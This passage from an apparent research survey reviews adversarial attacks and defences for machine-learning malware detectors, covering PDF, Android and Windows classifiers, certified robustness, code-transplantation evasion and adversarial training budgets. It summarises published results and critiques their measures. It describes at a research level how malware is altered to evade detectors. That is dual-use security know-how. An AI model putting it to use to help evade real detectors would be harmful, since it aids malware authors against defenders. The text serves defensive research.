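Mimicry+ makes malware resemble the benign files that the detector scores as safest. According to Tong and colleagues' conference slides, the real-valued PDFRate caught 6% of these attacks after training on EvadeML's files and 100% after training on altered feature vectors. The binarized version, which had withstood EvadeML without adversarial training, caught 84%, so its earlier perfect score depended partly on the choice of attack. An older, weaker form of mimicry had little effect on either version.

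Under MalGAN, which only adds features, most detectors trained on EvadeML's files caught nothing, while those trained with conserved features caught everything. The researchers didn't build PDF files for this attack because they considered adding objects to a document easy. The last attack exploited an error in the software that extracts PDFRate's features to hide the conserved features from the detector. A classifier that used only those features caught nothing, but the binarized PDFRate trained on whole vectors with the conserved features fixed still caught 98%.

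Tong and colleagues conclude that training in feature space generalises better than training on one real attack. The amount of training data could explain part of this, because EvadeML supplied at most 40 new files per round, while the feature-space attack altered every malicious training file. Al-Dujaili and colleagues also credited variety in the training examples for their most robust network. Tong and colleagues list other limits, including testing only one defensive method, one norm and one file format.

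### Counting subtrees

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a different distance, the number of subtrees directly under the document's root that differ between two files, however much each one differs. In their data, the detector's 3,514 path features fall into 42 such subtrees.

| Change to the document | Most features that can change | Subtree distance |
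|---|---|---|
| Anything under `/Metadata` | 4 | 1 |
| Anything under `/Pages` | 1,195 | 1 |
| Anything under both | 1,199 | 2 |

An attacker who pastes a thousand benign pages into a malicious document changes only one subtree of the file. But the same edit could flip 1,195 features, which at a λ of 0.005 would carry a penalty of almost 6. A norm-based attacker would hardly ever consider it, which may partly explain why training on altered feature vectors protected the structure-based detectors so poorly.

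Chen and colleagues then required the detector to keep flagging malware after any change in a given class. Property A covers any deletion within one subtree, and property B covers any insertion within one subtree. Property C covers deletions in two subtrees, property D covers insertions in 41, and property E covers insertions anywhere. Property E gives the same guarantee on malware as a monotonic detector, but places no condition on benign files.

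For a file that starts with nothing under `/Pages`, Property B alone includes at least 2¹¹⁹⁵ vectors, too many to check one by one. Instead, the method lets every feature in the chosen subtree range over an interval, from 0 to 1 for a path that the attacker could insert. It then bounds the network's output for all values in those intervals at once. If the malicious score stays above the benign score even at the worst bound, this certifies that no insertion in that subtree can change the label. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the worst-case loss from these bounds.

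The intervals also include documents that no longer work. Chen and colleagues accept this as long as false alarms stay low, so they start with a distance of one. This budget, too, is therefore based on what the defender can tolerate rather than on what the attacker can do.

The table shows false alarms and the percentage of the 3,416 malicious test files that have a certificate. The trained networks are named after their properties.

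| Detector | False alarms (%) | Deletion in 1 subtree (A) | Insertion in 1 subtree (B) | Deletion in 2 subtrees (C) | Insertion anywhere (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained on A and B | 0.15 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 1.78 | 7.67 | 99.04 | 0 | 99.04 |
| Robust A+B | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 |
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.99 |

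As expected, the monotonic detector has nearly complete protection against insertions and almost none against deletions. Robust A+B protects against both insertions and deletions at a distance of one, but its false alarm rate is eight times that of the ordinary network. Protecting against unlimited insertions raises the false alarm rate about as much as the monotonic constraint does.

Attacks can still fail when the certificate rate is 0, because the bounds may be loose. The adversarially trained network had no certificates for insertions, but a gradient attack limited to one subtree failed on 84.6% of files. The same kind of attack failed on 94.7% when insertions were allowed anywhere. A perfect search would succeed at least as often with more freedom, so the gradient search must have stalled on some files.

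### Changed features and edited files

Chen and colleagues also attacked the detectors without regard to the five properties. They measured the effort by the number of features changed and by the number of edits to the file, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a part of the document.

In feature space, a gradient attack got every malicious file past the ordinary network by changing at most 19 features. The researchers then tried to turn 495 of the altered vectors into real documents. Averaged over 13 neural networks, robust accuracy was 0.62% on the vectors and 35.23% on the features of the rebuilt documents. When only documents that still worked as malware counted as successful attacks, it was 94.25%. An exact search for the smallest number of changes always evaded the monotonic detectors with 15 or fewer, but none of the rebuilt files was malicious because the search had deleted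 the exploit, as described in the argument about single deletions.

An improved version of EvadeML produced working malware and gave very different numbers:

| Detector | Fewest changed features in any successful attack | Changed features needed to evade on all files | File edits needed to evade on all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49 | 133 | 2 |
| Adversarially trained on A and B | 39 | 252 | 6 |
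| Ensemble trained on A and B | 134 | 300 | 7 |
| Robust A+B | 159 | 475 | 43 |

Against the ordinary network, one edit was enough for 99.6% of the files, yet every successful attack changed at least 49 features. A budget of 20 features, like the one Grosse and colleagues set for Android apps, would have excluded all of these real attacks and included all of the gradient attacks, few of which produced working malware. (EvadeML doesn't try to keep the number of changed features low, so real attacks with fewer changes may exist.)

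The measured benefit of the defence also depends on whether one counts edits or changed features (the L0 distance). Evading Robust A+B took 3.6 times as many changed features as evading the ordinary network, but about 21 times as many edits. Chen and colleagues then adapted their attack to spread its edits over more subtrees. This made it stronger by number of edits, with the median against Robust A+B falling from 11 to 8, but weaker by L0 distance, with the median rising from 228 to 289 changed features.

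Against the monotonic detector, the adapted attack moved the exploit elsewhere in the document. A single move reduced robust accuracy to 29.7%, and changing ten features was enough for every file to evade the detector. Robust A+B+E still withstood an attack that combined moving and spreading on 44% of files after three weeks of computing, but the researchers say the search had stalled and needs improvement.

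None of the five properties covers reverse mimicry, which inserts malicious content into a benign file, because they apply only to changes to files that are already malicious. Robust A+B caught none of 250 reverse mimicry files. The monotonic detector caught 48.8% and Robust A+B+E caught 50.8%, a difference of five files.

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt both defences and tested them on newer files, including 24,000 benign documents such as bills, forms and books. The share of benign files flagged rose from 5.0% in the old collection to 12.6% in the new one for the detector based on Tong's method, and from 1.9% to 25.3% for the one based on Chen's. Both still caught about 97% of the new malware. The small loss of accuracy on clean files in the original studies was therefore partly due to the old collection, whose benign files were less varied.

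Liu and colleagues also flipped features without a distance limit, but they didn't turn the altered vectors into documents. Their gradient attack got every file past the detector based on Chen's method, but only 6% past the one based on Tong's. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, Robust A+B+E also had 0% robust accuracy on altered vectors, but 87.9% when the altered files had to work as malware.

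## Android apps with transplanted code: when more changed features do not mean a harder attack

In Chen and colleagues' PDF tests, a single edit could change dozens of features, so the number of changed features was a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Android researchers found the same problem with a defence designed to make attackers change more features.

### A cap on every weight

Training can give a few features of the linear DREBIN detector very large weights, and an attacker who changes only those features can evade it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, worked out how far the score can fall for each changed feature. If w₍₁₎, w₍₂₎ and so on are the weights in descending order of size, changing K features lowers the score by at most

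|w₍₁₎| + |w₍₂₎| + … + |w₍K₎| ≤ K · max |w|

An app that scores s above the threshold must change at least s / max |w| features to evade the detector, where max |w| is the largest absolute weight. A defender who lowers this weight raises the minimum.

Their detector, Sec-SVM, is an ordinary support vector machine except that every weight must stay between a lower and an upper limit, which forces training to spread the evidence over many features. To choose the limits, the researchers scored each candidate on its detection of unaltered malware, plus a small bonus for its average detection as the number of changed features grew. They therefore used the Hamming distance both to design the detector and to test it.

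The Sec-SVM paper tested its detector on 10,000 DREBIN features, with the false alarm rate held at 1%. The attacker knew every weight and could add any feature, but could remove only features that came from the code. The detection rate fell to 60% after two changed features for the ordinary detector and after fifteen for Sec-SVM. The paper calls this an improvement of about ten times, but it is 7.5 times. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. On unaltered malware, Sec-SVM did only slightly worse than the ordinary detector.

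A detector that takes fifteen feature changes to evade is a better defence than one that takes two only if each further change makes the attack harder. Demontis and colleagues gave reasons to think it does. A defender can ignore code that the app never calls, which forces the attacker to alter code that does run. Android checks that code and closes the app if it finds an error, so every extra change is another chance to break the malware. They concluded that changing many individual features may be very difficult in practice. But their targeted attacks altered only feature vectors, so they did not measure this difficulty.

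### Four constraints on a real app

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) built modified apps to test the assumption that changing more features makes an attack harder. They set no limit on the number of changed features, but asked researchers to state four constraints on the modified file and specified these for their own attack on Android detectors.

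| Constraint | What researchers have to state | Answer for the Android attack |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | which changes the attacker can make automatically | add code from benign apps, remove nothing |
| Preserved semantics | how they know that the malware still works | the added code never runs |
| Plausibility | why the app would look normal to a person inspecting it | the added code comes from real apps |
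| Robustness to preprocessing | which cleaning steps, without machine learning, the change survives | removal of redundant code, among others |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same way. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore treat semantics as preserved if two apps give the same results on every test in a set, so the strength of the constraint depends on the tests.

The preprocessing constraint weakens the 2016 attack by Grosse and colleagues. If a defender discards permissions that the code never uses, many of the added manifest features disappear, whether the budget is 20 or 200 features.

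### Side-effect features

Transplantation copies a piece of code, along with everything it depends on, from a benign app into the malware. The attacker usually wants one feature from the piece but gets all the others too.

Let φ(z) be the feature vector of app z, and let x be the vector of the original malware. A search in feature space finds a perturbation δ* that would make the detector label the app benign. The attacker then builds a real app z′ that comes as close to this as possible, and its vector is

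φ(z′) = x + δ* + η

where η contains the side-effect features. In an example from Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, the aim is to add one web address. The transplanted code also brings in a class for reading phone information and a call that sets up a network request.

Pierazzi and colleagues compare this step to the projection in projected gradient descent. Here the search produces a vector that no valid app has, and building the app moves it to one that a valid app does have. But projection onto a ball has a formula and gives the nearest allowed vector. The only general way to find η is to build the app, and a nearer valid vector may exist. The same code can also have different side effects in different apps.

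Side-effect features can raise or lower the score. If δ* already gives the lowest score the rules allow, η can't reduce it. If δ* only just crosses the threshold, η may lower the score further or raise it back above the threshold.

### When an evading vector implies an evading app

Let Γ be the four constraints on real apps, and let Ω be the corresponding rules for feature vectors, such as "no feature may be removed". Every app that satisfies Γ has a vector that satisfies Ω, but some vectors that satisfy Ω don't correspond to any such app. Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about the relationship between Γ and Ω.

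The first result is a necessary condition: a real attack can exist only if an evading vector exists within Ω.

1. Suppose the attacker has built a valid app that the detector labels benign.
2. Let δ† be the difference between its vector and the original, including all side effects.
3. Because the app is valid, δ† obeys Ω.
4. The vector x + δ† therefore evades the detector within Ω.

If defenders prove that no vector within Ω evades the detector, no valid app does either. Transplantation only adds features, so a monotonic detector would keep flagging the malware. Pierazzi and colleagues mention this defence but object to its manual feature selection and lower detection rate.

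A perturbation budget usually invalidates step 3. If Ω allows at most 20 changed features and a valid app changes 50, that app lies outside Ω, and a certificate for a Hamming ball of radius 20 does not cover it. The necessary condition holds only when the rules for vectors are at least as permissive as the real constraints.

The sufficient condition is that an evading vector exists within Ω and that, for every perturbation Ω allows, the attacker knows a valid change to the app that produces exactly that perturbation. The proof assumes that the attacker can change any single feature without affecting the others, so applying these changes one after another produces x + δ* with no side effects.

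Photographs meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but software generally does not. The condition is much stronger than an attacker needs, since one reachable vector that evades the detector is enough. The transplantation attack works even though its side effects violate the condition. If some features can be changed separately, the attacker can also restrict the search to those. Most permissions in an Android manifest can be changed nearly independently of other features.

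### The test on 170,000 apps

Pierazzi and colleagues collected 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They trained DREBIN and Sec-SVM on a random 66% of the apps and tested them on the rest, which included 5,952 malicious apps. DREBIN detected 5,330 of these and Sec-SVM detected 4,108, or 69%. The researchers attribute this gap partly to Sec-SVM's cap on feature weights and partly to training that converged less well. Malware that Sec-SVM already misses needs no changes to evade it, so its lower detection rate must be weighed against any robustness it gains.

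The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. In the low-confidence attack, the attacker added pieces of code until the detector's score fell just below the threshold. In the high-confidence attack, the attacker kept adding code until the score was well inside the range of benign apps.

| Detector | Attack | Detected malware | Share the tool could process | Evasion among processed apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
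| DREBIN | low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | high confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | high confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, which Pierazzi and colleagues put at more than 50 on average. But inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than 2,000. When the finished apps were measured against benign apps, the results also differed little between the two detectors. The researchers conclude that measuring the attacker's effort with an Lp norm overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM.

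The 100% success rates exclude apps on which the transplantation tool crashed. The researchers attribute these crashes to bugs in a research prototype, which is plausible, but an attacker using that prototype would have met them too. If crashes count as failed attacks, the low-confidence attack succeeded on 89.5% of the malware that DREBIN detected and 80.4% of the malware that Sec-SVM detected, so the failure rate nearly doubled, from 10.5% to 19.6%. The two groups of apps were different, so the cap may not fully explain the increase. Still, having to change more features may have made the attack somewhat harder, as Demontis and colleagues expected, though far less than the difference between two and fifteen changes suggests.

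The attacker's full knowledge also favours the attack. Someone who had to guess the weights would choose worse pieces and might need many more of them against Sec-SVM. The random split favours the detectors, because malware changes over time and a detector trained on older apps makes more mistakes on newer ones. The researchers mixed the dates so that the malware would be familiar to the detectors and they could attribute evasion to the attack rather than to the passage of time.

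### Eight features or one piece of code

A defence can force an attacker to change many more features without adding much work. Suppose a malicious app scores 2.0 above the detection threshold. If each harmless feature the attacker adds can lower the score by up to 1.0, the attacker needs at least two. If the defence caps that reduction at 0.25 per feature, the attacker needs at least eight. Measured by the number of changed features, the cap makes the detector four times as robust.

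Suppose instead that the attacker inserts borrowed code, and each piece brings ten harmless features, all with the largest weight allowed. Under the cap of 0.25, one piece lowers the score by 2.5, which is enough to evade the detector, as one piece would be without the cap.

| Largest weight | Single features needed | Pieces of code needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
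| 0.05 | 40 | 4 |

The inequality behind Sec-SVM still holds, since the attacker needs to change at least eight features and the inserted code changes ten. But the attacker's work depends on how many pieces of code they must insert, and in this example they need a second piece only if the cap on feature weights falls below 0.2.

If the piece also brings in three suspicious features as side effects, each with a weight of 0.25, it lowers the score by only 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75, and the attacker needs another piece. A cap can therefore add some work for the attacker, but how much depends on which features occur together in real code.

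Spreading the weights evenly may even help this attacker. Demontis and colleagues found that Sec-SVM gave almost all features about the same absolute weight. Against an ordinary detector, the attacker has to find code that contains one of a few valuable features, whereas many pieces of benign code will contain several features that are useful against Sec-SVM.

### What happened when others rebuilt the apps

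Scano and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 malicious apps from 2018, with detectors trained on apps from 2014 to 2017. The original code produced four apps that evaded DREBIN and none that evaded Sec-SVM. They traced the failures to a conflict between two parts of the tool. After they fixed the conflict, the attack succeeded on every app.

They also counted the changed features in the finished apps. For comparison, they ran an attack that flips individual features in the vector without side effects.

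| Average number of changed features | DREBIN | Sec-SVM | Sec-SVM relative to DREBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features flipped in the vector | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 times |
| Transplantation, estimated in advance | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 times |
| Transplantation, measured in the finished app | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 times |

These figures support Pierazzi and colleagues' conclusion more directly than their own test does. Sec-SVM multiplied the number of features the attacker had to change by six when the attacker could flip features one at a time, but by only 1.3 in real apps. Most of the difference comes from code that the tool imported to satisfy dependencies, which the advance estimate did not include. The imported code added about 16 features against DREBIN and 13 against Sec-SVM, so the number added hardly depended on the detector.

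Much of the distance between the original and the altered app thus comes from unneeded changes the tool makes. A budget of 20 changed features would exclude the average transplanted app for both detectors, although changing one well-chosen feature is usually enough to evade DREBIN. The transplanted apps also had about 900 altered components on average and were 24% larger.

Pierazzi and colleagues had checked that their apps would install and start on an emulator. Scano and colleagues ran the original and altered apps on a phone and compared the calls they made to system functions. Before a second repair, none of the altered apps got past startup, because the tool had inserted copies of Android's own classes that the system rejected. After that repair, all 50 sampled apps ran without crashing, but only 32 (38 in the paper's text) made the same calls as the originals. Some mismatches may come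 from the measurement, since the method also failed to reconstruct the calls of two apps altered with the researchers' own attack.

Counting only the 32 apps as successes would lower the attack's success rate from 100% to 64%. Demontis and colleagues were therefore right that extensive changes can break an app. But the number of features the attacker wants to change does not reliably predict when this happens, because even an attack that needs only one feature may import hundreds of components.

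### Limits without a norm

Without a norm bound, the attacker in the transplantation experiment is still limited by the list of allowed changes, the plausibility checks and the search.

The attacker may only add code, and does not use obfuscation because antivirus companies often treat it as suspicious. The code comes from a pool built in advance, with up to five pieces for each of the 500 features that count most strongly towards a benign label, or at most 2,500 pieces. In the Android attack of Yang, Lie and Papernot, the size of the pool seemed to matter more than the number of additions, so the limits of 500 features and five pieces are part of the attacker's budget, although they are not described that way.

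The plausibility checks set further limits. The attack tended to add too many permissions, so the researchers allowed each transplanted piece to add at most one, and none that Android classes as dangerous. They based this rule on preliminary experiments and didn't measure how many permissions would alert an analyst. They set no limit on other properties, but checked afterwards that most of the altered apps fell within the range of benign ones. They used two ranges. The wider one covers 99.7% of benign apps, so an app can be larger than almost every benign app and still pass. The narrower one runs from the first quartile to the third, as in the rule of Grosse and colleagues.

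Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in the extended journal version of the Pierazzi paper, replaced the "robustness to preprocessing" constraint with "absent artifacts", which concerns traces that would reveal the manipulation, even if no cleaning step would remove them. The misplaced Android classes that Scano and colleagues found are a likely example, since a defender could search for them without machine learning. How strict the constraint is depends on how hard the defender looks, so somebody still has to choose a limit.

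The search for a working attack also has to stop at some point. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026), a study of how to generate training data for Windows malware detectors, argues formally that no fixed number of search steps is enough for every combination of file, detector and attack. Let V(m) be all the variants of a malicious file m that still work, and let E(m, D) be those that detector D labels benign. If E(m, D) is empty, no attack can succeed, but the argument holds even when it is not empty.

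The argument is correct, but we can conclude little from it about any particular detector. E(m, D) is empty if the detector flags every file. It is also empty if the attacker can only add features and a monotonic detector flags m. A fixed pool of 2,500 pieces allows only finitely many combinations, but there are 2²⁵⁰⁰ of them, a 753-digit number, too many for any search to try.

Rullo also ran eleven attacks on 285 malicious Windows files, with a detector that reads raw bytes. Attacks with full knowledge of the detector were limited to 15 steps, and attacks that used only its output were limited to 80. Rullo chose these limits to balance running time against the number of successes. The most successful attack found no evading variant for 3.5% of the files, the least successful found none for 99%, and all eleven combined found none for 1.7%. The attacks differed in what they could change as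 well as in how they searched, so the step limits don't explain the whole spread. Still, the detector's measured robustness depended heavily on which attack was used.

A limit on the search matters most when an attack fails, because the number of steps, the size of the pool and the treatment of tool crashes may all have contributed to the defence's apparent success. A longer search would have made no difference if every altered app already evaded the detector and still worked.

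Norm-free constraints are easier to assess than an epsilon but harder to compare with one another. A malware analyst can judge whether an attacker would avoid requesting a dangerous permission, but has no obvious way to judge whether 20 changed features is the right number. However, raising a Hamming budget from 20 to 50 always gives the attacker more options, so researchers can plot how a detector performs as the budget grows. Two sets of norm-free constraints may have no natural order, for example if one allows obfuscation but forbids new permissions and the other does the reverse.

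Researchers can recover some of this comparability by counting what the attacker does. Scano and colleagues limited their attack to 50 changed features when the attacker knew the detector. When the attacker could only query it, they set separate limits of 300 changes to the app and 40 queries. With the limit on changes fixed at 300, the attack succeeded against one Android detector on 66% of apps after 10 queries and on 85% after 40.

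## Adversarial training: which training budget protects against real attacks

Adversarial training needs a perturbation budget to define the set of altered programs that the defender's own attack searches, but real attackers can go outside that set. Defenders want to know which budget produces a detector that withstands working malware. They also want to know whether they can train on quick attacks on feature vectors instead of modified programs, which take far longer to make. For PDF files, Tong and colleagues found that training on altered vectors protected some detectors completely and others only partly. Studies of other kinds of input seem to contradict each other.

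### Cheap examples in three domains

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares realistic training examples with unrealistic ones, which are easier to generate. An example is realistic if it could exist outside the feature space, such as a file that still runs. The study covers text, Windows malware and botnet traffic (network traffic from computers that an attacker controls remotely). In each domain, the researchers trained one classifier on realistic examples and another on the same number of unrealistic ones, then attacked both with realistic examples.

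The difference in generation time was largest for malware. PGD took 0.002 seconds per example. AIMED, which edits the executable and runs each variant in a sandbox to check that it still works, took 45.3 seconds, or 22,650 times as long. Realistic examples took 7.9 times as long to generate as unrealistic ones for botnet traffic and about four to five times as long for text.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent against a realistic attack.

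| Input | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
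| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

For text, the unrealistic attack replaced letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while TextFooler replaced words with synonyms. Training on letter changes helped, but always less than training on synonyms, even when the letter-change training ran for 20 passes through the data instead of five.

For botnet traffic, training on unrealistic PGD examples, which take little compute to generate, worked as well as training on realistic FENCE examples. FENCE keeps traffic features consistent with one another when it changes them, so if it adds packets, for example, it also adds bytes. None of the PGD examples were consistent in this way, but training on them within an L2 distance of 12 stopped every FENCE attack. The Neris result is the most convincing because the ordinary detector failed completely under attack. The Rbot and Virut detectors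 had areas under the ROC curve of only 63.5% and 80.0% on unaltered traffic, so robustness adds little to their practical value. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

The malware detector was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with 24,222 features, and the researchers retrained it on altered versions of 1,500 malicious files. Training on PGD examples raised robust accuracy by 0.58 percentage points, or about six files in a test set of just over a thousand. Training on examples from MoEvA2 lowered it slightly, to 75.75%. MoEvA2 alters vectors but follows some rules about Windows files, such as keeping the total number of imported functions consistent with the individual ones. Without those rules, robust accuracy fell to 75.35%. Training on AIMED's own files raised robust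 accuracy by 19 points and slightly improved accuracy on clean files.

Raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that examples that don't help at a small scale never will, whatever the computing budget. This conclusion goes beyond what they tested. At the speeds they report, PGD generates 6,000 examples in 12 seconds, while AIMED takes about 19 hours to generate 1,500. PGD could generate about 34 million examples in that time.

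The choice of classifier may also have made PGD less effective. A random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the researchers generated the examples on a separate neural network and then retrained the forest on them. Those examples may not have exposed the forest's own errors.

### Aggressiveness

The researchers tried several budgets ε for the malware experiment, but raising ε above 0.1 did not increase the largest distance that PGD moved an example. AIMED moved its files much further than PGD moved its examples.

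Raw distances are hard to compare between domains, because a distance of 12 may be large in one feature space and small in another. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore divide the distance an attack moves an input by the distance to the nearest example of the target class that the classifier labels correctly:

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xₙₙ)

Here x is the original, x̂ is the attacked version, xₙₙ is that nearest example, and D is Euclidean (L2) distance. If the nearest correctly labelled benign program is 10 away and the attack moves the malware by 5, the aggressiveness is 0.5.

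| Input | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Windows malware | 0.02 (PGD) | 42.26 (AIMED) |

An aggressiveness of 42 means that the altered file is 42 times as far from the original as the nearest benign program is. An L2 ball around the original large enough to include the altered file would also include benign programs, so no L2 budget could cover this attack without requiring the detector to label benign programs as malware.

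AIMED's average aggressiveness of 42.26 probably overstates how far the attack moves a typical file. The published standard deviations are 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, but they are probably swapped. MoEvA2's average aggressiveness is only 0.02, and non-negative numbers with such a small average can't vary that much in a sample of a few thousand. If they are swapped, a few files that moved enormous distances would account for most of AIMED's average.

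Direction matters as well as distance. Cosine similarity is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged about 0.9 between the realistic and unrealistic attacks for text, 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic, and 0.39 for malware. PGD changed nearly all the malware features a little, while AIMED changed 266 features in every file, many of them related to imported functions, and left others alone. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in direction, distance and the features they change. This fits all three domains, but the domains also differ in classifier and training method, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

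### The same limit in training and in the attack

In a study first posted in December 2024, Bostani and colleagues used L0 budgets throughout. With their Rubik framework, they varied one part of adversarial training at a time and trained more than 1,000 Android detectors over six months. They used two collections of apps and two sets of yes/no features, the 10,000 most distinctive from DREBIN and the 379 in RAMDA. The classifiers were a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a neural network.

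The main experiment used two feature-space attacks for training, PGD and the greedy method JSMA, which Grosse and colleagues had adapted for Android. The budget ranged from 5 to 100 changed features in steps of five. A budget of 100 is 1% of the DREBIN vector and 26% of the RAMDA vector.

The researchers then tested the detectors with two realistic attacks on 1,000 malicious apps. The transplantation attack of Pierazzi and colleagues uses full knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid uses only the detector's verdicts. Both had to stay within the budget used in training.

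At a small budget, an ordinary detector may already withstand many of these attacks, and robust accuracy alone would credit adversarial training with that. Rubik therefore measures relative robustness:

R_rel = (R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v) × 100

Relative robustness is (R_h − R_v)/(1 − R_v), where R_h is the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained detector and R_v is that of the ordinary one under the same attack and budget. If training raises robust accuracy from 20% to 60%, it gains 40 of the 80 possible points, so relative robustness is 50%. A rise from 80% to 90% also scores 50%. The measure is useful for comparing training methods, but a buyer choosing between the two trained detectors would also want to know that the first misses 40% of attacked malware and the second misses 10%.

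The effect of adversarial training on clean apps depended mainly on the classifier. The table gives F1 scores in percent for the first app collection after training on PGD, JSMA or the transplantation attack.

| Classifier | Features | Budget | Ordinary training | PGD | JSMA | Transplantation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | DREBIN | 50 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Decision tree | DREBIN | 70 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
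| Linear | DREBIN | 100 | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Neural network | RAMDA | 90 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Decision tree | RAMDA | 75 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Linear | RAMDA | 25 | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |

The linear classifier's F1 score fell 13.5 points at a budget of 100 on DREBIN features and almost 20 points at a budget of 25 on RAMDA features. It has a single weight for each feature, so it can't treat a feature as suspicious in altered malware and harmless in benign apps. The neural network could adapt, and its F1 score hardly changed. Realistic examples did little damage to any of the classifiers.

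Bostani and colleagues also tried training budgets from 100 to 800 on the DREBIN features, without changing the attackers' limits. The larger budgets brought negligible gains or made things worse. This is to be expected with sparse vectors, where a few dozen additions can already give malware every feature of a typical benign app. With a budget of 800, much of the training is on vectors that the permitted attacks can't reach.

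Robustness did not rise steadily with the budget between 5 and 100. With PGD training on RAMDA features, the decision tree's robust accuracy against transplantation was 58.1% at a budget of 50, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. The neural network stayed between 55% and 59% over the same range. The researchers had seen the F1 score vary between runs with identical budgets, but they fixed the random seeds instead of repeating each run. The tree's drop at 55 may therefore be chance, which is a reason to distrust any defence tested at only one training budget.

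A stronger training attack did not reliably give a more robust detector. Classifiers usually mislabel PGD's examples with more confidence than JSMA's, but in one comparison of 240 detectors trained with JSMA, half were more robust than their PGD counterparts. Li and colleagues designed PAD to find nearly the worst possible attack during training, but Rubik's results suggest that this isn't always necessary.

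### Training on one real attack and facing another

Training on realistic examples looks like the obvious remedy if the defender can afford it. But Rubik's neural network with DREBIN features, trained at a budget of 50, shows a problem:

| Training examples | Robust accuracy against transplantation (%) | Robust accuracy against EvadeDroid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transplantation attack | 63.6 | 0.3 |
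| JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 |

The network trained on the transplantation attack withstood that attack best but had almost no defence against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA's vectors, which need not correspond to any working app, protected against both attacks and was only four points less effective against transplantation. Transplantation and EvadeDroid both produce valid apps but change different features. A detector trained on one learns to rely less on the features that attack changes, whereas JSMA can choose from a wider range of features.

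Bostani and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing how often training and attack changed each feature. Where protection carried over from one attack to another, many of the same features were important to both. The researchers found no reliable link between robustness and how smooth the classifier's decision boundary was.

RAMDA has only 379 features, so the attacks have fewer ways to differ. With these features, training on EvadeDroid protected the neural network and the decision tree against both realistic attacks. The linear classifier trained on EvadeDroid had 31.7% robust accuracy against transplantation with RAMDA features and 0.5% with DREBIN features.

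Several earlier findings suggest the opposite. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, 2022) reports that retraining Android detectors on feature-space attacks did little or nothing against attacks on real apps, while retraining on one real attack might help against others. Similarly, in the text experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on TextFooler also protected against a second attack that replaces words with synonyms.

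Cortellazzi and colleagues added a study of adversarial training to the extended version of the transplantation paper. According to Bostani and colleagues, the study found that detectors trained on realizable examples withstood realistic attacks better than detectors trained on unrealizable ones, and that unrealizable examples lowered performance on clean apps. The Rubik experiments support only part of this. Realizable examples did preserve clean performance, but their benefit for robustness depended on the features, the classifier and the attack used in the test. Unrealizable examples harmed the linear classifier far more than the neural network. Cortellazzi also worked on Rubik, so this is partly a group revising its own conclusions.

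The time needed to make realistic examples also limited Rubik. Building a modified app takes more than 200 seconds, so the researchers worked out in advance which features each transplant changes and applied those changes directly to the feature vectors, which took about a second per example. Even so, one pass through the training data took around 15 hours for the neural network.

### Training on the changes an attacker can make

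Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, defined their training budget as a list of permitted changes. They worked with a component of a commercial antivirus product that classifies reports of what a program did in a sandbox. A report lists what the program used, such as files, registry keys, commands and system functions. The attacker may add entries of any kind and replace most kinds, for example by choosing another file name. The attacker may not remove entries or replace system functions, because that could break the malware.

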